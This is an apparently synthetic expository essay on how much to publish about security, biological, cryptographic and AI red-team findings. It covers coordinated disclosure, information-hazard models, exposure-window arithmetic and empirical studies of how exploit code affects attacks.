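# How much to publish about an attack: partial disclosure in software security, biology, cryptography and AI red-team reports

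## What is published and what is held back in each field

Partial disclosure means publishing that an attack exists, and some details about it, while withholding what a reader would need to carry it out. Security researchers do this when they announce a flaw in a program but withhold the code that exploits it. Biologists occasionally do it when they report a dangerous property of a microbe but leave out part of the laboratory method. Some prominent teams in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, signatures and other cryptographic schemes, did it in 2026. AI companies face the same choice whenever they publish a red-team report, which describes things that might cause harm and that testers got a model to do or found it could do.

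People cannot guard against an attack they have never heard of, and nobody else can check an unpublished result. But a public warning reaches would-be attackers at the same time as everyone else. Biologists and ethicists have long debated this problem as one of dual-use research, meaning research whose results can be used for both protection and harm. *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, by Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues, applies the idea to programmers who write attack code.

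### Five levels of detail

How much a publication gives away is a matter of degree. Suppose a locksmith finds a way to open a common hotel lock without its key. From least to most revealing, the locksmith could publish:

1. That an attack exists. Some hotel locks open without their key.
2. What it affects and how badly. This would cover the maker, the model, how many doors carry it, and whether an intruder leaves any trace.
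3. The general kind of weakness. The fault lies in how the lock checks a card, say, and the bolt is fine.
4. A method others could reproduce. These are written steps that a competent locksmith could follow.
5. A working tool. Anyone who holds the device against the door can open it.

Operational detail is the part of a finding that lets a competent reader reproduce the attack. It begins at the fourth level, and a partial release normally stops before it. Where it begins also depends on the reader. A remark about how the lock checks cards may give a lock designer most of what they need to reproduce the attack, even if it means nothing to a hotel guest.

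Software security has documents at every level of this scale. The notices from Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, are among the sparest. Within about a week of reporting a flaw to a vendor (the company or project that makes the product), the team publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the vendor's deadline for fixing the flaw. Willis (2025), who announced the practice for the team, called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". One entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the running list of these notices, gives a reference number, Apple, "macOS Frameworks", a report date of 30 October 2026 and a deadline of 28 January 2027. A reader learns that a flaw exists and roughly where, but not how severe it is.

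CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an international programme that gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, so that a software maker and a hospital's IT department can be sure they are discussing the same one. The programme authorises other organisations, many of them software makers, to write the entries, officially called "CVE Records" since 2020 (CVE Program, 2020). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require each entry to name at least one product, state the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to another public source. The rules do not require attack code or a severity score, although CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners, urges software makers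 to supply the score.

A plain CVE entry sits at the third level, which gives the general kind of weakness. An entry can reveal more when two flaws look alike, because the rules then recommend naming the component or function at fault. That detail narrows the search for attackers as well as defenders. The page an entry links to may contain anything up to working exploit code.

Security people call that code a proof of concept (PoC), meaning code that shows a flaw can be exploited. Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who write PoCs and found that they disagreed about what counts as one. The most modest kind only makes the target crash. One developer accepted only automated code that anyone can run with the same result, and another described an ideal in which the user types in a network address and gets complete control of the machine. The crash program belongs at the fourth level,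 and the program that gives complete control belongs at the fifth. A defender who hears only that a PoC was published therefore learns little without knowing which kind it is.

A biology paper ordinarily reaches the fourth level because journals expect a methods section full enough for another laboratory to repeat the work. Cutting that section brings the paper down to the third. Readers still learn what organism the authors studied, what they found, why it matters and perhaps the broad approach, but they lose the means of repeating the work, which is how they would usually check it. Such a paper looks unfinished, whereas a software advisory without exploit code looks complete to most of its readers.

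Cryptanalytic claims vary more in how much they disclose. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, named the scheme that a future quantum computer could break, the known algorithm their attack builds on and the size of machine it would need, which shows precisely how serious the weakness is. They withheld the circuits, meaning the exact sequence of operations. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, disclosed much less. The companies reported weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" but named no algorithm or method. They said that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat.

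Announcing that an attack exists can have effects even without any details, and these effects differ by field. Google Project Zero (2019) argues, in an FAQ last updated in July 2025, that announcing a flaw in a large piece of software gives an attacker nothing materially useful, since all complex software has flaws. The risk was greater for Babbush and Neven because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on trust, so an unsupported claim to have broken its cryptography could do damage even if it were false. They addressed this risk with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

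### Who hears first, and when

A finder also has to choose whom to tell first and how long to wait before telling everyone else. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* sets out the main positions. It comes from CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which describes itself as the oldest organisation that coordinates the handling of software flaws.

Non-disclosure keeps all details of a vulnerability private, sometimes by contract. Some vendors prefer this, and so do some researchers with secrets to protect. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, including the proof of concept, and gives the vendor less than a day's warning or none. Its supporters think that customers have a right to know what is wrong with the products they own, and that vendors fix flaws faster when customers are angry. Some open-source projects use a version of full disclosure for their own flaws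 because they want as many people as possible to review the fix.

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw first reports it privately to those who can fix it and proposes a date for publishing it. The two sides try to publish together once a patch is ready. If the vendor never answers, or the two cannot agree on a date, the finder may publish when the proposed time is up. The period of secrecy is called an embargo. People used to call coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC dropped that phrase because it found "responsible" too vague and thought it drew attention to who was good or bad and away from the problem itself.

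Security researchers added a deadline to this arrangement after trying it without one. Google Project Zero's researchers had let vendors set the timetable for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. A fixed date gave vendors a reason to hurry without giving attackers the details on the first day. By July 2025, Project Zero counted 95.5% of its 2,131 reports as fixed under deadline.

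Governments have since adopted coordination as official practice. CISA's guide notes that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers operating there to maintain a disclosure policy, and that a US directive requires federal civilian agencies to publish one. The guide also warns against long embargoes, because an attacker may find the flaw independently and each extra person who knows about it could leak it.

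AI has made the first of those worries more serious. From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors up to 90 days to produce a fix and users another 30 to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls that timetable "clearly insufficient" now that language models help attackers find and exploit flaws faster and make it more likely that several people will find the same one. The team will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announces that it will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The change takes effect in 2027, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

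A researcher who follows every rule of coordinated disclosure still has to decide how much detail to release, including whether to post the proof-of-concept code. CERT/CC notes that a coordinated disclosure may end in either limited or full publication. It describes limited disclosure as a further policy, in which the finder withholds the proof of concept or other technical details to slow attackers down until a fix is in place.

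The amount disclosed can also vary by recipient. One developer whom Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed sends complete PoCs to a national authority he trusts but keeps them from the public. Another rarely shows his code even to vendors, because he has heard of people who submitted theirs and saw it online a few days later.

### Why the software model does not carry over

Software security researchers usually withhold details only temporarily. Project Zero keeps the technical description of a vulnerability private while the vendor works on a fix, then publishes it. This makes sense because there is a vendor to press and a patch to wait for. Cryptography and biology have weaker equivalents of the vendor and the patch, or none at all.

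| Field | Who decides what to publish | What a fix is | How long a fix takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | The finder and the vendor, sometimes with a coordinator such as CERT/CC | A patch that users install, or a change of settings in the meantime | Days to months |
| Cryptography | The authors, sometimes after consulting a security agency | A different scheme, in every system that relies on the weak one | Years |
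| Biology | The authors with their journal and funder, sometimes on the advice of a government advisory board | A vaccine, a treatment or better detection, if one is possible | Often years; there may be no fix |

Vendors fixed nearly all of the 1,927 software flaws that Google Project Zero counted from February 2015, when it began to offer a two-week grace period, to July 2025: 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. These figures count a flaw as fixed when the vendor repairs it, which can be before users are protected. Willis points out that when a chip maker repairs a driver, phone makers must build the repair into their own updates, and phone owners have no protection until they install one of those updates. Hardware flaws can take longer still. Project Zero made an exception for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws, which stayed under embargo for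 216 days.

A weakness in the mathematics of a cipher can't be patched, so everyone who uses the cipher has to move to another one. Babbush and Neven date Google's move to quantum-resistant cryptography from 2016, and the company's timeline runs to 2029, a span of thirteen years for one unusually well-staffed organisation. Urgency can shorten the schedule. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have brought their migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US National Security Agency had also asked the operators of national security systems to speed up. It is much less clear whether banks, hospitals and the makers of cheap connected devices can move at that pace.

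Whom researchers consult before publishing also varies by field. A software researcher who finds an ordinary bug needs to talk only to the vendor. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, and Babbush and Neven also engaged with it before publishing.

The software disclosure model fits biology least well, because no company can patch a virus or the human immune system. Health authorities can prepare if they are told what to prepare for, but a 90-day deadline would not put pressure on any particular organization. If no vaccine or treatment is in prospect, there is no obvious date when the withheld methods become safe to publish, so details that would be withheld only briefly in software may have to be withheld indefinitely.

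All of these choices depend on whether withholding a level of detail hinders attackers more than it hinders defenders. Attackers need time and skill to work out the missing detail, while defenders who lack it may be unable to test whether a fix works, recognise an attack in progress or judge how urgently to act.

CERT/CC holds that publishing quickly, before anyone has reviewed the flaw or found a way to limit the harm, only exposes the public to attack. Google Project Zero holds that once a patch is out, attackers soon extract the details from it whatever the finder withholds, while defenders, who seldom have the resources for the same analysis, keep asking for more detail. These views are compatible, because the first concerns the time before a fix and the second the time after. Together they imply that how much to publish depends heavily on the exposure window, the time between attackers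 being able to use a finding and defenders having protection from it. Outside software, that window may last for years.

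## Estimating who gains from each added detail

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, built a theory on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Swire, an American law professor, wanted to explain why experts in computer security and the military followed opposite rules. Computer security experts said that there is no security through obscurity, while military experts held to the wartime slogan that loose lips sink ships.

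Under Swire's model, both groups can be right. Publishing is better when it helps defenders much more than attackers, as open-source programmers believe of their code, and secrecy is better when disclosure would help attackers much more, as with the location of a minefield. Publishing information that everyone already has does little for either side, a case Swire calls the public domain. The hard case, which Swire calls information sharing, is a detail that helps both sides a lot. Most candidates for partial release are of this kind.

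A friendly review, Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), called the model only "semi-mathematical" because it ranks each factor high or low without attaching numbers. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, complained that Swire wrote as if disclosure meant publishing every detail, which supporters of disclosure do not want. Both criticisms matter for a partial release, because the finder has to ask Swire's two questions again for each detail, and a rough number is more useful than a ranking when the answers are close.

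### What a detail gives attackers

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire 2001), an early draft of the model, explains the value of secrecy with a pit covered in leaves. The pit works well on the first trespasser but badly once somebody has survived it and told their friends. Secrecy is therefore weak wherever attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Software meets all three conditions, because a hacker with a copy of a program can attack it at home as often as they like. By the same reasoning, secrecy should be worth more in biology, where each attempt takes materials, laboratory time and skills that people seldom write down.

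A paper that withholds its method can still help an attacker. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general approach, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a promising line of attack. Cutting the methods section from a biology paper removes much of the data hazard but leaves the other two. Bostrom adds that demonstrating that something is possible can itself encourage others to try. For a similar reason, *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a weakness in DNA-order screening software against proving it with real biological material.

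Swire and Bostrom disagree about information that is already public. In Swire's public domain case, repeating it does little harm. Bostrom thinks repetition can be dangerous, because an adversary faces a vast search for the best way to do damage and publicity narrows it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) give him some historical support in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, where they report that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Learning that an attack may be possible helps attackers less in software, if Google Project Zero is right that they already assume every large program has flaws.

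How much an attacker gains also depends on what the attacker can already do. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of skill, who can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. This zone differs for each part of a publication. A new insight helps strong researchers who had nearly found it themselves, while finished code helps weaker ones, because strong researchers could have written the code from the paper.

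Lewis and colleagues apply the same idea to findings that are easy to rediscover. Such a finding can circulate widely if the likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated, because they probably have it already. Publishing it is risky if the likely attackers are many and unskilled, because many of them would not have found it alone. They also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the most hazardous piece is the one that is hardest to find. That piece may be a laboratory technique rather than the headline result. A piece can also become more dangerous over time, as the equipment needed to use it gets cheaper.

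Shevlane and Dafoe include attackers' own ability to discover a finding in the estimate, but they exclude the argument that another team will soon publish the same thing anyway. They ask researchers to choose the rule they would want their whole field to follow. That seems right as far as it goes, since a field would never withhold anything if every team published because it expected another team to.

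### What a detail gives defenders

A detail helps defenders only if they don't already have it and are able to use it. Someone must then work on a remedy, and the remedy must be possible and reach the people at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe use these conditions to explain why software security came to favour openness. A patch is usually quick to write, removes the flaw completely and spreads through automatic updates.

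In fields other than software, publishing the details of an attack can do less to help defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

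Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research is closer to these cases than to software. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 and critics used arguments from computer security to oppose the delay. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that much AI misuse exploits social habits. Criminals had used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Detection software might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening calls would mean surveillance and false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

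The argument fits some AI findings better than others. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves see a stronger case for publishing when somebody can impose a fix centrally, as a website's owner can. A company that runs a model on its own servers is in much the same position if testers find a hole in its safeguards. The case is weaker for tools that use a model to attack other people's systems. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that such an agent has no particular target, so its builders have no vendor to warn or patch to wait for.

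Secrecy can also do harm when it keeps details from defenders. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who withheld the genetic sequence of an apparently new botulinum toxin because no antitoxin existed. Withholding it also limited how many laboratories could work on an antitoxin. Swire and Lewis both hope to avoid this problem by telling only defenders, but whether that works depends on how many defenders there are. Swire notes in a draft that a fix that must reach millions of computers will not stay secret for long.

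### Calculating the exposure window

We can use these estimates to calculate the exposure window. If attackers can use the finding *A* days after publication and defenders have protection from it after *D* days, the window is *D* − *A* days, or zero if the defenders are protected first.

Withholding a detail usually delays both attackers and defenders. If full publication would let attackers strike after *A* days and make defenders safe after *D* days, attackers have a window of *D* − *A* days. If withholding delays attackers by *a* days and defenders by *d* days, the window becomes (*D* + *d*) − (*A* + *a*), which is shorter by *a* − *d*, so withholding helps only if it delays attackers longer than it delays defenders. If defenders would have been safe first anyway, there was no window to shorten and withholding can only do harm.

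The figures in this example are invented:

| Release | Attackers ready (*A*) | Defenders protected (*D*) | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Day 1 | Day 20 | 19 days |
| Partial | Day 10 | Day 25 | 15 days |
| Partial, with fast reconstruction | Day 2 | Day 25 | 23 days |

In the middle row, withholding delays attackers by nine days and defenders by five, so the window shrinks by four. In the last row, attackers work out the missing part almost at once, so withholding delays them by only one day while still delaying defenders by five, and the window grows by four. The break-even point is day 6. If the finder thinks attackers will need longer than that, partial release is better than full release. Otherwise, full release is better.

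Real values of *A* are hard to find, although *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks came sooner after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, says language models make it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement, so the value of *A* may be falling.

Nothing obliges the finder to compare only two options. For the locksmith with the hotel lock, the calculation can run once for each level of detail, again with invented figures:

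| Most revealing detail published | *A* | *D* | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack exists | Day 40 | Day 90 | 50 days |
| Maker and model | Day 30 | Day 45 | 15 days |
| General kind of weakness | Day 22 | Day 35 | 13 days |
| Written steps | Day 5 | Day 32 | 27 days |
| Working tool | Day 1 | Day 31 | 30 days |

Naming the model lets burglars act ten days sooner and hotels 45 days sooner, because a hotel can't replace its locks until it knows they are the bad ones. Publishing the steps lets hotels act only three days sooner, and burglars 17. On these figures, the locksmith should publish no more detail than the general kind of weakness, but could still send the steps privately to the manufacturer. Different figures would change how much to publish.

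### Attackers, rediscovery and missing fixes

Using a single value of *A* assumes that all attackers are equally able. If full release in the first example includes a working tool, everyone is ready on day 1. After a partial release, five expert groups are ready on day 2 and 50 competent ones on day 10, while 500 unskilled ones need more than 25 days. Multiplying each category's window by the number of attackers in it gives a crude total in attacker-days, which is 10,545 for full release and 865 for partial release. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the unskilled attackers.

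If the five expert groups are the only attackers, the totals are 95 for full release and 115 for partial release, so withholding makes matters worse. Lewis and colleagues drew this distinction between a few skilled attackers and many unskilled ones. Sharing, which Swire discussed, can also overturn the result. If one expert group posts a tool on day 2, all 555 groups have a window of 23 days, and the total rises to 12,765, more than under full release.

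Independent rediscovery limits how large *A* can be, because an attacker who finds the flaw unaided doesn't need the missing detail. If that happens on day 5 of the partial release, the window is 20 days, slightly longer than with full release. The older evidence on how often it happens is mixed. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes a RAND study of one group's private collection of exploits. The chance that somebody else would discover a given flaw was 5.7% within a year and below 1% in the first 90 days, but the collection was small and perhaps unusual. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found in *Taking Stock* that more than 60% of rediscoveries of flaws in Android and Chrome happened within a month of the original disclosure.

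AI bug-hunting has probably made those figures too low. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion among open-source software maintainers, Stanley (2026) was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, replied that independent groups using such models were already reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. At Samba, Bagnall estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs get more than one report.

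These are maintainers' impressions, and they count only finders who came forward. They leave out hostile finders because, as another contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* observed, a hostile second finder attacks during the embargo instead of sending in a duplicate report as a well-meaning one would.

The calculation changes again if defenders will never have protection, whatever anyone publishes. *D* then has no value and withholding cannot delay it, so every day of delay for attackers is a gain. With invented figures, keeping attackers away for two years of a ten-year period leaves eight years of exposure instead of ten.

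When nobody has found a fix yet, withholding details can delay the fix more than it delays attackers. Suppose that full publication would let attackers act at once but lead to a treatment in four years. Withholding delays the attackers by two years and the treatment by three, to year seven, because fewer laboratories can work on it. Attackers then have five years before a treatment arrives, instead of four. A finder who intends to withhold a detail indefinitely because no remedy exists should first ask whether somebody would need that detail to develop one.

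### What the calculation leaves out

Defenders become safe on different days. Suppose half the affected systems get the patch on day 5 and half on day 45. The average is day 25, as in the partial release above. If attackers are ready on day 10, the first half has no exposure and the second half has 35 days, so the average exposure is 17.5 days. It would be 15 if every system were patched on day 25. Bagnall describes this spread within a single company, where engineers work full-time planning upgrades to the cloud systems while their own workstations update themselves.

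Attackers may also never use an open window. CyberScoop reported that the security firm VulnCheck had identified 1,061 flaws found with AI help in the first half of 2026, and that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. The finder should therefore care more about a window on a flaw that attackers want to exploit than about a longer window on one they will ignore.

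The harm from a day of exposure also varies. Lewis and colleagues compare the botulinum case, where the worst outcome was probably a new weapon of terror, with a paper on a modified mousepox virus, where it was a vaccine-resistant form of smallpox. They thought the balance might favour at least limited disclosure for the toxin, but wanted a stronger case for disclosure for the virus. They also treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, since underestimating such a hazard is more harmful than overestimating it. A finder whose estimate of *A* runs from day 2 to day 10, on both sides of the break-even point, can't decide from the arithmetic but may be able to decide on these grounds.

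Public scrutiny has a value that does not show up in any one window. Swire argues in the draft that attacks and published criticism push designers to build better products later. Outsiders who can see the details can also hold a system's owner to account. Shevlane and Dafoe leave wider benefits, including scientific progress and economic growth, out of their analysis, but warn that these may outweigh a loss in security. Government agencies and companies with market power often estimate *A* and *D* themselves, and Swire argues that they tend to keep more secret than is good for society.

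## Whether withholding exploit code slows attackers

An experiment could measure how long withholding exploit code delays attackers. Researchers would take a few thousand newly patched flaws, publish working code for a random half, and count the attacks that followed on each group. Nobody is likely to run it, since it would give criminals working code for half the flaws. Researchers have instead compared flaws whose finders chose to publish different amounts of detail. Software is the best field for such comparisons, because sensors on company networks record huge numbers of attacks.

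### Full against limited disclosure

The study closest to that experiment is Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. They had 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for the patterns of known attacks. The systems belonged to 960 firms, all clients of one security company, and the alerts they used date from 2006 and 2007. Mitra and Ransbotham matched the alerts to published flaws and compared flaws released through full disclosure with those released through limited disclosure.

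After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms. Firms not yet attacked also faced a higher risk of a first attack on any given day. The total number of attacks was about the same either way, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws started and ended sooner. The effect of full disclosure was larger when many flaws were disclosed together, perhaps because attackers prefer to act when security staff are overstretched.

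Immediate disclosure seems to have had little effect on the amount of harm. In another analysis of alerts from 960 clients, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) found that it only slightly increased the share of targets attacked and slightly decreased the total volume of attacks. It mainly changed when the attacks came.

In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, published on the LSE Business Review blog, Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) argue that attackers gave up sooner after full disclosure because defenders had put countermeasures in place sooner. They do not conclude that limited disclosure is better. In terms of the exposure window, full disclosure brought forward both the day attackers were ready (*A*) and the day defenders were safe (*D*). The study does not establish which moved further.

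Its comparison also differs from the choice a finder faces in a partial release. Limited disclosure here means telling the vendor or security companies before telling the public. A flaw handled that way may still have been published in full, including exploit code, a few months later. So the result is decent evidence that giving defenders a head start delays attacks, but weak evidence about the effect of never publishing exploit code.

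Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, looked at publication and patching separately. Flaws that were still secret, or public but unpatched, attracted fewer attacks on average than flaws that were both public and patched. After allowing for the time since publication and patching, however, they found that a patch for an already known flaw reduced attacks, whereas a patch for a previously unknown flaw set off a spike in attacks that slowly died away. Many attackers presumably learned of the flaw from the patch, which fits Google Project Zero's view that patches give attackers the details anyway.

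Publication puts pressure on vendors to fix flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This supports announcing the flaw, but it is a weaker reason to publish the exploit, because the finder can send that to the vendor privately.

### Exploit code before and after the patch

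Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* deals with exploit code itself. Kenna commissioned the study and supplied data on nearly 500 organisations, the security company Fortinet contributed records of attacks, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, did the analysis. Kenna sold software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, partly by predicting which ones attackers will use, so it had some commercial interest in a finding that flaws with published exploits are more likely to be attacked.

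Cyentia's study covered 59,695 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, attackers had used 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Among the flaws with public exploit code, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when the code came out before the patch than when it came out after.

The evidence supports the direction of the effect more strongly than that figure for its size. The previous edition of the study put the shift at 47 days, and Cyentia explains that the average grows with the observation period because the two timelines keep diverging.

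Cyentia found no sign that early exploit code made defenders hurry, which might have justified publishing it. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when the exploit came out before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. Security companies were also slower to release signatures, the patterns by which a detection system recognises an attack. According to SC Magazine, they took a median of 27 days when the exploit came first, compared with four when the patch did.

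Cyentia also considered whether early exploit code only made existing attacks visible sooner. If attackers had been active all along, recorded attacks should have jumped on the day a detection signature became available. Sensors did detect attacks on 17% of the exploited flaws that day, but those detections made up less than 0.2% of all recorded activity, so most of the attacks came later.

This is good evidence for holding exploit code until there is a patch, which coordinated disclosure already requires. It is much weaker evidence about what a finder should do afterwards, because every flaw in the 98-day comparison eventually had public code and only the order differed. The study also counted anything from a proof of concept to a finished attack tool as exploit code, so it cannot show whether a modest demonstration is safer than a complete one.

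A second comparison, more relevant to withholding, covers only flaws that attackers exploited. Those with public exploit code attracted nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without it, spread across six times as many organisations. Kenna Security notes that some common kinds of flaw need no special code to exploit, which might distort the comparison. Among flaws that let an intruder run programs remotely on the victim's machine, the ratio was nearly 30 to one.

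### Attractive flaws attract both code and attacks

A serious flaw in a product that millions of people use attracts both criminals and researchers who want to show how bad it is. Public code and attacks would then turn up together even if no attacker ever read the code, so those ratios alone can't establish that the code caused the attacks.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Of 10,000 flaws, 1,000 are worth attacking. Researchers publish exploit code for 60% of the flaws worth attacking and 2% of the others. Attackers use 30% of the flaws worth attacking and 1% of the others, regardless of whether code has been published.

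| | Flaws | Attacked | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | 780 | 182 | 23% |
| No public code | 9,220 | 208 | 2.3% |

Attackers are ten times as likely to exploit flaws with public code as those without, although publishing the code had no effect. By Cyentia's percentages, attackers used 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of those without, a ratio of nearly eight rather than ten.

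Causation can also run from attack to code, because researchers analyze attacks that come to light and publish what they find. Measurement adds another bias, since defenders can use public code to write signatures that let sensors record attacks they would otherwise have missed.

This means the 15-fold ratio is more a rough upper limit on the effect of publishing exploit code than an estimate of it. Nobody should expect a flaw to attract one-fifteenth as many attacks just because its finder kept the code private. But this doesn't prove that public code is harmless.

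A change in April 2026 provides a cleaner test of part of the question. Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, through Project Glasswing. The firms began to disclose many more flaws in their own products. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared them with 26 large firms outside China that did not yet have the model.

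Researchers kept writing exploits at the same rate per flaw, so the number of Glasswing firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds. But the number that attackers used within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month. Under a standard scoring system, the new flaws had about the same estimated chance of exploitation as earlier ones. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws with the best expected return.

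The count is too small to rule out a moderate rise in attacks, though it does rule out a doubling. It also concerns the total supply of exploits, so it cannot show what would have happened with a flaw especially attractive to attackers if its finder had withheld the code. It is still evidence against the idea that each published exploit leads to a new set of attacks.

Some attackers do not need public code. About two-thirds of the exploited flaws in Cyentia's data had no public exploit code. VulnCheck (2026) found that roughly a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit by January 2026, so the criminals must have written their own or obtained one privately.

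### Attackers who avoid extra work

Withholding exploit code should mainly affect attackers who would rather not write their own. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model* that this describes most mass attackers, who go after any vulnerable machine they can reach rather than a chosen victim.

In their model, adding an exploit for a new flaw to an attack kit has a fixed cost, and the old kit loses value as people install patches and antivirus updates. If an exploit initially works on a fraction *θ* of *N* machines, and protection spreads at a rate *λ*, about *Nθe*<sup>−*λt*</sup> machines remain vulnerable after time *t*. The attacker waits to build a new exploit until it would compromise enough additional machines to cover the cost.

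Suppose an exploit for a new flaw would open 400,000 machines, but the attacker's old exploit still opens 250,000 of them. If each machine is worth ten cents, the extra 150,000 add $15,000. An attacker who must spend $20,000 to write the new exploit will stay with the old one, but will switch if somebody publishes code that can be adapted for $2,000. The figures are invented, but they show how publishing code could set off attacks that would otherwise have happened months later or not at all.

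The model's predictions fit the attack records that Allodi and colleagues took from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software. When the same software on a machine was attacked twice, the second attack usually exploited the same flaw as the first. A new flaw became more likely only when the attacks were more than two years apart, and the flaws attackers used took three or four years to turn over completely.

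This supports withholding code from mass attackers, as long as writing an exploit stays expensive. The Symantec records predate capable language models, which can cut that cost even if nothing is published. The attacker model also does not cover spies and others who have a particular target, and who may be willing to pay the $20,000 for a single victim.

In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) studied mass attackers by recording the traffic sent to servers they rented from Amazon's cloud. They ran around 300 at a time and kept changing the servers' internet addresses. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact these servers, so the traffic came largely from people and programs scanning the internet. From March 2021 to March 2023, they recorded exploit attempts against 63 newly published flaws.

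The study first judged coordinated disclosure by whether events happened in the desired order, for example whether a fix was ready before attacks began. It used a method from CERT/CC that compares the result with chance. If the desired order occurs with frequency *f*, and would occur at random with frequency *c*, the skill is (*f* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). For example, an order expected half the time by chance that occurred three-quarters of the time has a skill of 0.5. Across the study's 63 flaws, disclosure did better than chance but worse than in earlier data on Microsoft products alone.

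One measure counts disclosure of a flaw as a failure if a single attack comes before defenders have a rule to block it, even when nearly all the attack traffic comes afterward. By that measure, disclosure was effective only 56% of the time. When Pauley and colleagues looked at the attack traffic instead, they found that detection rules available at the time would have stopped 95% of it. That figure assumes that networks install new rules automatically, though many do not.

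The study did not compare flaws with and without public code, so it did not test whether withholding code slows attackers. Its results do suggest that acting slightly too late to stop the first attacker may still stop most of the others.

### How long exploit code stays private

A finder who withholds code cannot stop somebody else from publishing it. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) measured how often public exploits appear and how soon. Of 75,807 CVEs over six years, 3,164 had public exploits, and about 4.1% of CVEs got one within a year. For those that did, the median wait was two days, but a minority took long enough to raise the mean to 91 days.

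Whether anyone published exploit code depended heavily on the type of flaw and only slightly on its severity score. About 96% of flaws had no public exploit within the year. The question of whether to withhold code therefore arises for only a small minority of flaws, and Householder and colleagues give little reason to expect that code for those flaws will stay private for long.

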